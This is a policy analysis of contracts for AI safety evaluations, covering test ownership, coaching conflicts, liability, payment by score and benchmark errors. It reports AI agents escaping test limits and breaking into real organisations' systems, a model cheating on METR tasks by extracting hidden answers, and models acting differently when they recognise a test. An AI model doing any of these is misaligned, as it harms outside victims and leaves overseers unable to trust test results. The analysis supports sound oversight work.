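Suppose an agency pays an evaluator $1.5 million to build a held-out test and run it on models from five developers. The evaluator then offers each developer a $300,000 course on preparing for this kind of evaluation. If all five accept, it earns another $1.5 million (the figures are invented). The evaluator can explain which subjects come up, how the scoring program treats partial answers and which tools the model will have, and supply similar practice questions, all without revealing a question from the test.

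The scores would rise, and the agency would not know how much of the increase was real. The table shows what happens under each set of rules if the parties add no terms of their own.

| Rules | What the evaluator can do | What would prevent the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Pentagon contract | Sell the course, while the agency has unlimited rights in the test | A limit on the evaluator's use of the test and a ban on coaching |
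| OTA with no IP terms | Sell the course as the test's owner | The same two clauses, plus a licence for the agency |
| Federal prize | Sell the course as the test's owner | Written consent to both clauses as a condition of the prize |
| Prize with open release | Sell the course, but every developer already has the test | Nothing, because the secret is gone |
| UK option A1 | Nothing that uses the new IP outside the contract | The option itself, plus a ban on coaching from memory |
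| UK option A2 | Sell the course only with the buyer's approval | A refusal by the buyer |
| UK options A3 and A4 | Sell the course as the test's owner | A limit on use and a ban on coaching |

Unlimited rights expand what the agency may do but don't restrict the evaluator, because DoD leaves the supplier every right that it has not granted to the government. If the evaluator had shared the cost, the rules would also reserve commercial use for the evaluator for a time. The rules encourage suppliers to turn publicly funded work into products, which is sensible for a sensor or a battery but ruins a test that has to stay secret.

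The British A1 option comes closest to solving the problem, although it controls the use of IP rather than what the evaluator's staff remember. A course with no copied questions might not breach it. To stop the sale reliably, a contract under any of these rules should include terms like these:

- The evaluator may use the questions, answers and scoring rules only for the buyer's evaluations.
- The duty of confidentiality covers advice based on the test as well as copies of it, and lasts until the buyer retires the test.
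- The evaluator, its affiliates and its subcontractors may not sell preparation for this kind of test to the developers it covers, during the contract or for a fixed period afterwards.
- The evaluator must tell the buyer about all its paid work for those developers.
- If the evaluator leaks the test, it pays for a replacement.

The third term is the most important because the buyer can enforce it without proving what anyone said in a private meeting. It is likely to raise the price, since the evaluator gives up other income. The buyer can limit the increase by restricting only work related to the test and letting the evaluator sell its general tools.

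A weaker solution is an ethical wall, which separates staff who know confidential information from colleagues who could profit from it. The UK government's *List of changes for version 1.3 of the Mid-Tier Contract* (2025) lists a new template for an ethical wall agreement among the rules for ending a contract. A large consultancy might be able to keep the two groups apart, but in an evaluation firm of 15 people, the same few specialists would probably have to do both jobs.

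Taking a share of the proceeds from a held-out test would make matters worse, because the buyer would be earning money from the sales that made its test useless. The UK government's *Schedule 36 (Intellectual Property Rights)* (2023) has an option for royalties and clawback, which can be a fair way to repay taxpayers when a supplier sells other things they funded.

### Rerunning an old test with a new supplier

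Repeat evaluations are useful only if the buyer can tell a change in the model from a change in the testing. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the old supplier reported that a developer's spring model completed 35 percent of tasks, and a new supplier reports 45 percent for the summer model. The new supplier then runs the old test on the spring model and gets 42 percent. Seven of the ten points came from the change of supplier, and only three from the model. Without the rerun, the agency might have reported a dangerous jump in ability that came mostly from better testing.

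To do the rerun, the new supplier needs the questions, the answer key, the scoring software, the scaffold, the settings and the human graders' instructions. It also needs access to the old model. Under the ARIA terms, NIST would have deleted its working credentials within 60 days of the project's end, so NIST would have to ask the developer for access again. If the developer has retired the model, the new supplier can still rescore the saved logs. That would reveal any difference in grading, but not whether the new supplier is better at getting the model to perform.

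Under the default rules, the Pentagon can give the test to a new evaluator for government work if it has unlimited or government-purpose rights. If the old evaluator developed its scoring software entirely with its own money, the Pentagon gets only restricted rights. It may then run the software on only one computer at a time, which is poorly suited to thousands of agent runs, and the exceptions for outside contractors are narrow. The exception for firms that help manage a programme excludes affiliates of the original supplier's direct competitors, so a rival evaluator would probably not qualify.

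British terms are more helpful to a replacement supplier. Under option A1, the buyer's licence to the supplier's older IP is permanent and extends to a replacement supplier, even a competitor, that accepts confidentiality terms. Where the older IP is only necessary for using the test, or the supplier has customised it, the replacement may use and copy it but not adapt it. That could block a rerun if the old scoring program needs changes to handle a new kind of agent. A handover is also possible when the supplier owns the work, because under the UK government's *Schedule 6 (Intellectual Property Rights)* (2025) the buyer's licence to that work continues after the contract ends and can pass to others on similar confidentiality terms. Option A3 is a bad choice for repeat work because it gives the buyer a licence for the current contract only.

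### Why suppliers resist

A small evaluator's test suite may account for most of the company's value. A rival that receives it can bid for the next contract without having paid to develop it. If government buyers insist on the right to share test suites with rivals, evaluators may save their best tests for private clients and use weaker ones for government work.

Suppliers' reasons for resisting a transfer can also serve the buyer. Every extra copy of a test makes a leak more likely, and the original supplier may get the blame. If the new supplier runs the test badly, the results could damage the original supplier's reputation. Some of the software may belong to third parties whose licences forbid a transfer.

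Larger defence firms have had similar disputes. The Pentagon's deferred-ordering clause lets it order data it did not request in the original contract. The Pentagon says this covers commercial technical data, but NDIA, a defence industry association, disagrees. Nextgov reports that Congress also passed the 2026 defence act without a "right to repair", which would have made contractors supply the technical data the military needs to repair its own equipment. Agencies therefore can't count on Congress to give them access to a supplier's tools after they sign a contract.

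Agencies get a better deal on rights to data and software by asking for them before they choose a supplier. Under DoD rules, contracting officers must ask for a separate price for each piece of data or software where practicable. They may not make a bidder give up rights in software it developed with its own money, as a condition of the award, beyond what the standard terms require. An agency can therefore ask what each bidder would charge for the right to rerun its test and compare the prices, but it can't insist on that right if the software was privately funded.

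If the agency waits, the rules advise negotiating for extra rights to hold a new competition only when the likely savings exceed the cost of those rights. In the invented programme of 60 evaluations, the 40 left after the first year have a total price of $17.6 million. If a competitor with access to the test would charge 5 percent less, the right to give it the test is worth up to $880,000 in savings, plus whatever the agency would pay for comparable scores.

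The supplier may charge less for a narrow licence. The agency could keep the test on its own secure computers, where a successor could run it but not copy it, and agree not to let the successor use it for other clients. The agency could also use escrow, in which a third party holds a working copy and releases it only if the supplier goes bankrupt, leaves or loses the contract. The agency should have someone run the escrow copy once a year, because a test that only the supplier has run may not work when the agency needs it.

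## Who bears the loss when a test harms someone outside it?

An evaluator and its buyer can negotiate over cost overruns and ownership, but a company that suffers a break-in during their test isn't a party to the contract. It can sue for its losses, though the contract often determines who ultimately pays and whether they can afford to.

### The 2026 incidents

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test that OpenAI ran itself. OpenAI offered help in kind, including a joint investigation and access to its models for Hugging Face's defenders.

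Four developers then reported incidents in tests involving one contractor, Irregular. UK AISI hired this security company for cyber evaluations in 2024, when it was called Pattern Labs.

- Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company accepted that both sides had missed chances to prevent this, and promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".
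- OpenAI's models broke into a real website. Irregular told the company on 29 July, and had found no damage beyond the site's own data when OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident.
- Meta's model hacked an outside service. Meta confirmed Irregular's involvement, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.
- Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Google confirmed this only in September, as Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported.

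These accounts add up to eight outside victims, although two developers may have counted the same one. Irregular said all four companies' incidents came from the same problem. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. The test machines should have been isolated but could reach the internet.

UK AISI, a government tester, deliberately gave agents internet access in an evaluation that began on 25 July. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits. Two involved an OpenAI model and the rest involved another developer's models. Martin reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real software developers. UK AISI thinks one possible cause is that it had not told the agents what they could use the internet for.

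OpenAI also apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry because an unreleased model had entered several government websites during an evaluation in June (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). By October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (Reuters, *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity*, 2026). That count doesn't distinguish serious break-ins from minor events, so it is a poor measure of damage.

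After the first two developers came forward, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, but concluded that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". The later disclosures strengthen the case for a pattern, but the four Irregular cases are closer to one failure by a shared supplier than to four independent failures.

### Who has paid so far

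The victims seem to have borne most of their own costs. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026), when a lab's test agents break into another company, the hacked company pays for the cleanup. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's account of the Irregular incidents mentions compensation. Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any victims were considering legal action, and none of the four answered.

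Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help researchers build better defences (Jacobs, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). The request was meant to help the whole field, and the amount wasn't an estimate of his company's loss. In early August he said only that the talks were going well. He also said his company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for a long court fight with a major AI developer (*Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026)), and a right to compensation is of little use to a victim that can't afford to enforce it.

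Fortune (2026) estimated that OpenAI's own investigation used millions of dollars' worth of computing, though the company may have taken this from its existing research budget. Victims have to establish their losses separately. In *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*, Ticong advises them to record staff time, outside help and disruption from the start.

Two lawsuits could change who pays. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped The Intercept obtain the Pentagon's AI agreements, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September. The group wants a court order barring further unauthorised access and argues that OpenAI unfairly pushes the costs of its decisions onto others. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over the same incident.

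Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, explains that a California law prevents defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. The law doesn't settle how a court should divide a loss between a developer, an evaluator that set up the test badly and a buyer that asked for a risky test.

### What the contract can settle

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss, for example when an outside victim sues them. A liability cap limits how much one party can owe another under the contract. Neither binds the victim, who can still sue an evaluator for $5 million even if the evaluator's contract has a $450,000 cap. The evaluator therefore also needs the buyer or developer to indemnify it for anything above the cap.

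The contract can also require insurance, so that money is available to pay the indemnity. It should specify the amount of insurance, and the buyer should check that the policy covers this kind of test.

A warranty is a promise that something is true, such as that the test machines cannot reach the internet. If the promise is false, the buyer can claim without proving carelessness. In Anthropic's case, the two companies misunderstood each other about internet access, and the models were told in their prompt that they had none. Writing such a warranty might have exposed the misunderstanding before the tests began, especially if someone had been required to check every connection.

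Suppliers should also have to report incidents by a deadline. OpenAI learned in August that its model had accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurer, but didn't notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address. A contract could require the evaluator to tell the buyer and the developer within 24 hours, and could name the person who has to contact the victim.

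Some mistakes are found only months later. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recommends letting buyers ask afterwards whether their tests ran in a faulty environment. An evaluator can answer only if it records the exact set-up of each run. Storing those records costs little compared with OpenAI's review of roughly 50 petabytes of data.

Finally, each side should have the right to stop work when a test goes beyond its limits. UK AISI contained its incident within about an hour of detecting it, but that was three days after the evaluation began, so the right is of little use without monitoring. An evaluator that earns nothing until it delivers the report also has a reason to keep going, because a pause costs it money. The buyer could pay for idle time unless the evaluator caused the problem.

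After the Irregular and UK AISI incidents, OpenAI promised to review its arrangements with outside testers, including scope, isolation, monitoring, stop conditions and notification. It did not mention who pays for damage.

### What the US government can promise

A federal agency usually can't promise to cover any outside loss, however large, though a small evaluator might reasonably ask it to. Under the Anti-Deficiency Act (31 U.S.C. 1341), officials may not commit more money than Congress has appropriated. An unlimited indemnity could exceed any appropriation, so GAO has long treated such promises as violations unless another law authorises them. An official who knowingly and wilfully breaks this rule can face a fine or up to two years in prison. The act applies to OTAs as well as to standard contracts.

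An agency can promise to cover losses up to a fixed maximum if it reserves enough money to pay that maximum, but it then can't spend that money on testing. Reserving $5 million would tie up half of CAISI's $10 million annual allocation for a loss that would probably never happen.

The main exception for defence work is Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958. It lets the president authorise agencies to make contracts that help national defence without following some of the usual contracting laws. An executive order extends this to indemnities for "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks and exempts them from the normal limit on spending. Under the longstanding FAR procedure, the head of the department must personally approve the indemnity, and the contract must define the risk. The government then pays only for losses that insurance or another source doesn't cover.

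A test of whether an AI agent can disable an electricity grid might qualify as unusually hazardous, but a test of whether a chatbot gives biased advice would not. Even for a dangerous test, few evaluators could expect a cabinet secretary to consider an indemnity for a $450,000 job. An agency would do better to seek one approval for a whole programme. The order also covers the Commerce Department, so CAISI could in theory ask for an indemnity if its contract were connected with national defence.

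It is less clear whether the exception covers OTAs. Public Law 85-804 refers to "contracts" without limiting the term to FAR contracts, and a lawyer could argue that an OTA, as a binding agreement, is a contract in the ordinary sense. But 10 U.S.C. 4021, on which prototype OTAs also depend, describes other transactions as "other than contracts". The approval procedure is also in the FAR, which does not govern OTAs.

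The second reading seems slightly stronger, because Congress chose to put OTAs in a separate category. An evaluator with an OTA therefore shouldn't count on this protection unless the department confirms in writing, before any testing, that it has the authority and has used it. If the department is unsure, it could buy the dangerous part of the work under a FAR contract and keep the rest under the OTA. A similar law for military research, 10 U.S.C. 3861, raises the same problem because it also refers to contracts.

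### Who pays if nobody negotiates

Under a fixed-price FAR contract, the evaluator normally has to cover outside claims itself. A cost-reimbursement contract can protect it much better. Under the longstanding standard clause, the government repays the evaluator for uninsured claims over injury or property damage, even when the evaluator was careless, though not when its senior managers acted in bad faith. To comply with the Anti-Deficiency Act, the clause limits payment to the funds available when the loss occurs, so an evaluator with a valid claim could still go unpaid if the agency has no money left. The evaluator might also have to argue over whether a hacked company's investigation costs count as property damage.

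If an OTA does not address losses to outsiders, ordinary liability law applies, and the agency has not promised to help an evaluator that a victim sues. The victim would also struggle to recover from the agency, because the Federal Tort Claims Act generally lets people sue over the negligence of federal employees but not of independent contractors. A victim may therefore have a better chance of suing the government over a test that CAISI's staff ran than over one that CAISI bought.

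Of the three arrangements, federal prizes put the most risk on the people doing the work. Under 15 U.S.C. 3719, entrants must accept the risks of taking part and waive claims against the government, except in cases of wilful misconduct. They must also indemnify the government against claims by third parties, and either carry liability insurance or show that they can pay damages themselves, in an amount the agency sets.

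Insurance could therefore change who enters. In the earlier example of a $450,000 contest with six entrants, each entrant's expected gain was $12,500, so anyone paying a higher premium than that would expect to lose money. The agency could make this less likely by running the models in its own secure environment and setting a low insurance requirement. This would also be fairer, since an entrant who types prompts into an organiser's web page cannot control whether the model behind it can reach the internet.

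### Could a small evaluator insure the work?

A small evaluator can probably buy some insurance, but not enough to back an unlimited promise to pay for losses. Insurers have been limiting their exposure to AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, effective January 2026. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI risks. These exclusions are not universal, and general liability policies mainly cover injury and physical damage. An evaluator would more likely need professional liability or cyber insurance, and should ask the insurer to confirm in writing that it covers damage caused by a model under test.

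In 2025, however, some Lloyd's of London insurers began covering losses from underperforming AI tools, through a company called Armilla. But an agent assigned to attack computers with its usual safeguards switched off is a different risk from a chatbot that gives customers wrong answers. An insurer would have little loss history for pricing the agent's risk, because most of the 2026 victims have not published their costs.

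In Irregular's case, one mistake affected four clients, so an insurer could face several claims at once. Suppose an evaluator has a policy that pays up to $5 million a year, and the same mistake causes $5 million of damage in tests for each of four clients. The claims total $20 million, so the evaluator has no cover for $15 million. Irregular, which had raised $80 million from investors, might survive that loss, but a firm of 15 people with one government contract would not.

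### A $5 million loss from a $450,000 evaluation

The following figures are invented. An agency pays an evaluator $450,000 to test a developer's model, and the evaluator expects the work to cost $400,000. During the test, the model damages an outside company, which wins $5 million from the developer in court. The evaluator has no insurance, and all three parties have agreed in advance how to divide such a loss. Under the shared cover in the last row, the evaluator pays the first $250,000, and the developer and the agency split the rest equally.

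| Terms | Evaluator pays | Developer pays | Agency pays |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cap at contract value | $450,000 | $4.55 million | $0 |
| Uncapped indemnity, evaluator can pay | $5 million | $0 | $0 |
| Uncapped indemnity, evaluator has only $1 million | $1 million | $4 million | $0 |
| Shared cover | $250,000 | $2.375 million | $2.375 million |

If the victim does not sue, none of these terms helps it, and it bears the whole $5 million. The parties could avoid this by agreeing to pay reasonable cleanup costs without waiting for a lawsuit.

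How evaluators respond depends on how likely they think such a loss is. If one evaluation in 200 causes one, the uncapped indemnity costs a solvent evaluator an average of $25,000 per evaluation, half its expected margin. Raising its price to $475,000 would cover that average cost, but the evaluator could rely on the average only over a very large number of evaluations. In a programme of 60, it would have a 26 percent chance of at least one such loss. A single loss would exceed the $3 million it expected to earn from the programme at the original price, so a careful small firm would probably not bid.

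A careless evaluator might still promise the developer an uncapped indemnity. An evaluator with only $1 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the promise costs it at most $5,000 per evaluation on average. It could underbid a richer rival by $20,000 while offering the developer much less protection. An agency that requires an uncapped indemnity therefore needs to check each bidder's finances and insurance, or it may attract the firms least able to pay.

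If liability were capped at the contract value, a loss would cost the evaluator its expected margin on nine evaluations. That would hurt, but many firms could survive it. More evaluators would bid, but the developer might refuse access to its model, because it would bear over 90 percent of a loss that the evaluator may have caused. The developer could reasonably ask for an exception to the cap if the evaluator breaks its warranty about the test environment. A small evaluator would then need either insurance for that exception or a second, higher cap of perhaps $2 million.

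Shared cover should attract the most bidders, since the evaluator risks only its margin on five evaluations. It is also the hardest to arrange. To promise $2.375 million lawfully, the agency would normally have to reserve that money, which could otherwise pay for five evaluations. The developer would be protecting a firm that is supposed to judge its model independently, so the terms should not let the developer withdraw that protection because of an unwelcome report.

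An equal split isn't always fair. In Irregular's tests, the evaluator was in the best position to check whether its machines were isolated, so it should bear more of such a loss, up to what it can realistically pay. Lahav and UK AISI have argued that the best test of some models' hacking abilities may require controlled internet access. If an agency asks for that access, it should bear more of the risk. The developer should bear more if it supplied a model with its safeguards off and withheld what it knew about the model's behaviour.

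## Can payment depend on the score of a safety evaluation?

A buyer who wants to reward good results can reasonably let a small part of the payment depend on a model's score or an evaluator's findings, if someone other than the supplier can check them. Tying a large part of the payment to them is risky, because AI test scores are noisy, vary with how testers count results, and are easier to raise than safety itself.

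### What each payment rewards

A buyer can pay either the developer of a model or the evaluator that tests it according to results.

| Payment | What it rewards | What it tempts the payee to do |
|---|---|---|
| To a developer for passing | Few failures on one test | Train for the test, or retake it until lucky |
| To a developer for improving | Fewer failures than before | Start from a bad baseline, or hide failures |
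| To an evaluator per confirmed failure | Finding many failures | Collect easy failures and variations of the same one |
| To an evaluator for accuracy checked later | Results that hold up | Avoid difficult questions |

A bonus for passing gives money to developers whose models would have passed anyway, and does little for a developer far from the threshold. Paying for improvement avoids this, but a developer can earn more by starting with a worse model. Even an unchanged model can seem to improve by luck. If it fails 2 percent of the time, it will fail an average of four items in a 200-item test, and there is a 29 percent chance that a second test with new items will show at least two fewer failures than the first.

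An evaluator that earns a fee per failure has much the same incentives as a bounty hunter. Duplicates can inflate the count, as they did in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, so the contract has to define when two failures count as one. The evaluator also earns least when the developer has done its job well. The number of findings is also a poor measure of safety. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that the results of adversarial audits depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use.

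To pay for accuracy, the buyer can ask the evaluator for the probability of an event, such as a second team finding a failure rate above 1 percent. If the evaluator answers *p*, the buyer deducts a penalty proportional to (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the evaluator believes the probability is *q*, its expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. An evaluator that believes the probability is 70 percent expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70 percent and about 0.27 if it reports 95 percent.

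This rule gives the evaluator a financial reason to be honest, but the buyer should choose the questions, because the evaluator will prefer easy ones. The check also has to use a saved copy of the model. Otherwise, if an evaluator warns of a weakness and the developer fixes it, the predicted failure never happens and the evaluator loses money for a useful warning.

### Why a strong bonus can make the work worse

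In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained why tying pay strongly to what a buyer can measure draws effort away from what the buyer can't. They started with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The paper also mentions a South Carolina teacher who gave her pupils answers to the statewide test to raise her own rating.

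In one of the paper's examples, a homeowner hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not how much attention the contractor pays to detail. The contractor receives a fixed fee plus α for each unit of measured performance. Three assumptions matter:

- The job is worth nothing to the homeowner without some attention to detail.
- An hour of either kind of work costs the contractor the same effort.
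- The contractor will do a certain amount of work without any bonus.

If α is above zero, the contractor earns more by moving every hour to the measured task. The contractor then gives no attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing. If α is zero, the contractor doesn't mind how the hours are split and will follow the homeowner's wishes. The best contract therefore pays only a fixed fee, even if the homeowner can measure timeliness well.

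When the two kinds of work are less interchangeable, some bonus may be worthwhile. In simplified notation, the best bonus rate is:

α = (M − kU) / (1 + R)

M is the value to the buyer of a little more measured work, U is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and k is the amount of unmeasured work the supplier gives up for each extra unit of measured work. R grows with the noise in the measure and with the supplier's dislike of risk. Suppose M and U are both $1, k is 0.5 and the measure is perfect, so R is zero. The best bonus is then 50 cents. If noise raises R to 1, the best bonus falls to 25 cents. If U is $2 instead of $1, the best bonus is zero however good the measure is.

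In AI safety, unmeasured work could easily be worth that much. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that a paper Anthropic published on 13 November 2026 argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in the real world. A user can slowly change the context of a conversation until the model gives harmful information. A developer paid a large bonus when its model refuses single prompts has a financial reason to move staff away from that problem. An evaluator paid a bonus for the number of runs it completes has a similar reason to spend less time reading them.

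Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and giving another person the rest. A buyer could pay one firm for each reproducible security flaw it finds and pay another a fixed fee to judge the developer's overall safety case. Where a buyer can't measure performance well, it can restrict what evaluators do instead of using incentives, which is another argument for banning them from coaching developers.

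The model depends on suppliers doing useful work without a bonus. This is plausible for an evaluator that needs a good reputation to get its next contract, but less plausible for one losing money on a fixed-price contract. A buyer that drops the bonus therefore still has to check the work.

### Two British contracts to reduce reoffending

Public bodies have paid for results in social services for much longer than in AI. Two British programmes that paid for lower reoffending had very different outcomes.

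In 2010 the government agreed to pay investors if a support service at Peterborough prison reduced reoffending among men serving sentences of less than a year. The investors provided about £5 million. The contract counted every reconviction in the year after release, so the service still had a reason to help a man after his first reconviction. It also covered all eligible men who left the prison, including those who refused help, which stopped the service from earning money by picking easy clients. Independent assessors compared each man with about ten similar men from other prisons.

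The investors would earn a payment if reconvictions fell by 10 percent in any one group of about 1,000 men, or by 7.5 percent across all the groups. Reconvictions fell by 8.4 percent in the first group, so the investors earned nothing for it. They fell by 9 percent across the first two groups, and in 2017 the investors got their money back with a return of about 3 percent a year.

The assessors matched the men statistically rather than assigning them at random, so hidden differences may explain some of the effect. The result also cannot show how much of the effect came from the payment terms and how much from £5 million in extra services. The contract did succeed in a narrower way that matters for evaluations. Its measure was hard to improve without doing the work, and people outside the service did the counting.

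The government then extended payment by results to much of the probation system in England and Wales. From 2015, 21 companies supervised low- and medium-risk offenders, and part of their income depended on reoffending. In 2019 the National Audit Office reported that the proportion of offenders who reoffended had fallen by 2.5 percentage points since 2011. But the average number of new offences per reoffender had risen by 22 percent, so whether the results looked like a success depended on which measure a buyer used.

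Those figures depended partly on things the companies couldn't control, such as decisions by the police and courts. The companies earned less than they had forecast, and the government decided to end the contracts early. The audit office expected the government to pay at least £467 million more than the original contracts required. Probation had to continue, so the government could not let its suppliers fail. An agency that needs evaluations every quarter and has one qualified evaluator would be in a similar position, and a harsh outcome clause might not save it any money.

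### How often luck earns a pass bonus

Suppose an agency offers a developer a bonus if its model fails at most two items in a 200-item test, or 1 percent. The model's true failure rate is 2 percent, twice what the agency wants. If the items are independent, the chance of passing is the sum of the chances of no failures, one failure and two failures:

0.98²⁰⁰ + 200 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹⁹ + 19,900 × 0.02² × 0.98¹⁹⁸ ≈ 0.018 + 0.072 + 0.146 ≈ 0.235

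The model earns the bonus by luck about 24 percent of the time. If the developer can take the test four times and keep the best result, the chance that at least one attempt earns the bonus is 1 − 0.765⁴, or about 66 percent.

With a $500,000 bonus, a developer that has just failed the evaluation can expect to gain about $118,000 from another attempt. Trying again may cost it less than fixing the model.

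Larger tests help a lot. The table uses the same 1 percent threshold and adds a better model, which fails 0.5 percent of the time and so deserves the bonus.

| Items | Failures allowed | 2% model passes once | 2% model passes at least once in four attempts | 0.5% model passes once |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 2 | 24% | 66% | 92% |
| 400 | 4 | 10% | 34% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 4% | 99% |

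A thousand items are affordable when each is a single question that a program can grade, but may be too expensive when each is a task that takes an AI agent several hours and a person has to read what the agent did.

Fixing the number of attempts in advance is cheaper. Suppose the agency allows four attempts, adds the results together, and accepts at most eight failures in 800 items. The model that fails 2 percent of items then passes only about 2 percent of the time, while the better model passes 98 percent of the time. Requiring a pass on all four tests instead lowers the worse model's pass rate to 0.3 percent, but it also lowers the better model's to 72 percent. The developer should also have to name the version it is submitting before the test. Otherwise it could try many versions and submit whichever did best.

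Fresh items keep a developer from securing a pass by training its model only on the items it failed. Suppose the developer learns which four items its model failed and trains it on those alone. If the agency reuses the test, the model passes with no failures, although it still fails 2 percent of the time on other items. With new items, its chance of passing returns to 24 percent. But each new set gives the developer another chance to pass by luck, so the agency also needs to limit attempts.

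These calculations assume that failures on different items are independent, but many tests contain the same question in several wordings. If a 200-item test has 50 questions in four wordings each, and the model fails either all four wordings of a question or none, a single failed question is enough to lose the bonus. Because the test effectively has only 50 items, the chance of passing by luck is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 percent.

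Rare failures are even harder to measure. A model with no failures in 200 items could still fail up to about 1.5 percent of the time, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, the agency would need about 30,000 items without a failure. An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for that model, acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

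### When the score itself is in doubt

The parties can calculate sampling error before signing, but disagreement about what counts as a success is much harder to allow for.

In June 2026 METR tried to estimate the "50 percent time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

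A contract might pay a developer if its model's time horizon stays below 40 hours, as a sign that the model isn't yet dangerously capable. GPT-5.6 Sol's developer would be paid under the first method but not under the other two. If the contract required METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, the developer would gain when its model cheated, because cheating would lower the measured time horizon.

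Errors in the test can be just as serious. SWE-bench Verified, once a standard measure of coding ability, has 500 problems from real software projects. OpenAI audited 138 that its o3 model had not solved consistently. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported that at least 59.4 percent of these had faulty tests or descriptions. The sample was not random, but the faulty problems in it alone make up about 16 percent of the full set. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also reproduce parts of the problems or their answers from memory.

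OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. Its automated review, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4 percent), and experienced engineers found 249 (34.1 percent). Some tests rejected correct solutions, while others accepted incomplete ones. The best models had reached 80.3 percent, so at least about 8 points of that score, or 14 by the engineers' count, must have come from broken tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation.

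The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Both benchmarks test coding, not safety, and a carefully written private test may have fewer errors. But they were among the most widely used tests, and the developer recommending them needed many expert reviewers to find the faults. A three-year contract that tied payment to either one would have needed a replacement test.

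Small corrections also matter when payment depends on a threshold. Anthropic lowered one of Claude Opus 4.6's published scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 83.97 to 83.73 percent after finding three more unintended solutions. That correction would have cancelled a bonus that required at least 83.9 percent. A contract needs to allow time for corrections before payment becomes final, and a payment that rises gradually with the score is safer than one that jumps at a threshold.

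### Models that recognise the test

A correct test can still mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records of AI activity, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect recognition. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

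A buyer needs to know whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, not only whether they can recognise one when asked. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. In its experiment, 35 openly available models received harmful requests with varied framing. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the original requests, and with 13.2 percent when the prompt added that a grader would assess the answer. If payment required compliance below 15 percent, the average result would therefore fail with the original prompts and pass with the sentence about the grader.

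But compliance fell even further, to 12.2 percent, when the prompt described the situation as real. The models may have become more careful because the stakes seemed higher, so the result doesn't prove that they were trying to fool a grader. These figures come from an AI judge, but a simple keyword search found almost no difference between the framings.

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 may react more strongly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested the model in a programming environment where it could take a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight.

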